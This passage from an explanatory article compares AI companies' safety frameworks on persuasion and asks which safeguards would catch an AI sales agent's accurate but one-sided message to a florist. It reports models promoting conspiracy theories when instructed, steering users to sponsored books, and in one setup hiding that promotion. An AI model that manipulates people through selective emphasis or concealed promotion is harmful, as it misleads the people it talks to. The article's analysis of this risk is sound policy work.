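OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their safety frameworks in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion among four categories of serious risk that the company would track. A revision in April 2025 dropped it, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and through limits on political campaigning. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a capability that could require extra safeguards, with the threshold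 set at severe harm on a large scale.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals with individual conversations. It allows accurate, relevant appeals to self-interest but rules out creating false impressions, as the diesel message does, through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

But published rules don't guarantee behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution and still promoted conspiracy theories effectively when researchers instructed it to. In the book experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all steered people towards sponsored books on request, with no significant differences between them. Recommending a shop's books is ordinary selling, but one version of the instructions also required the models to hide the promotion.

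### What would catch the diesel message

An AI label would not protect the florist. The messages in the labelling experiment were accurate but one-sided, like the dealer's, and the label made no detectable difference to their effect. Disclosing the agent's stake would not help either, since the florist already knows that the agent works for the dealer. Instructing the agent to state only true things would not stop the message, because it is accurate.

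A warden has a better chance, but it would have to catch something missing from the conversation. In the investment decision, participants had already read each fund's odds and fees, so a warning only had to send them back to those facts. The florist has no insurance quote to check, so a warden would have to account for differences in insurance costs between vans and suggest that she ask about them. Her own buying agent could do the same if its instructions included asking for the full running costs. Simply refusing the first offer would get her a lower price on the same unsuitable van.

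The European ban might cover the technique, since the guidelines define an informed decision as one that takes in the risks and benefits of each option. But it almost certainly wouldn't apply here, because a loss of £200 a year is too little harm. Ordinary consumer law has a lower threshold, as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires only that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. The Commission's guidelines also cite an EU Court of Justice ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. A private buyer in the EU who heard only about the diesel might have a case, but the florist is buying the van for her shop, and the directive covers only sales to consumers.
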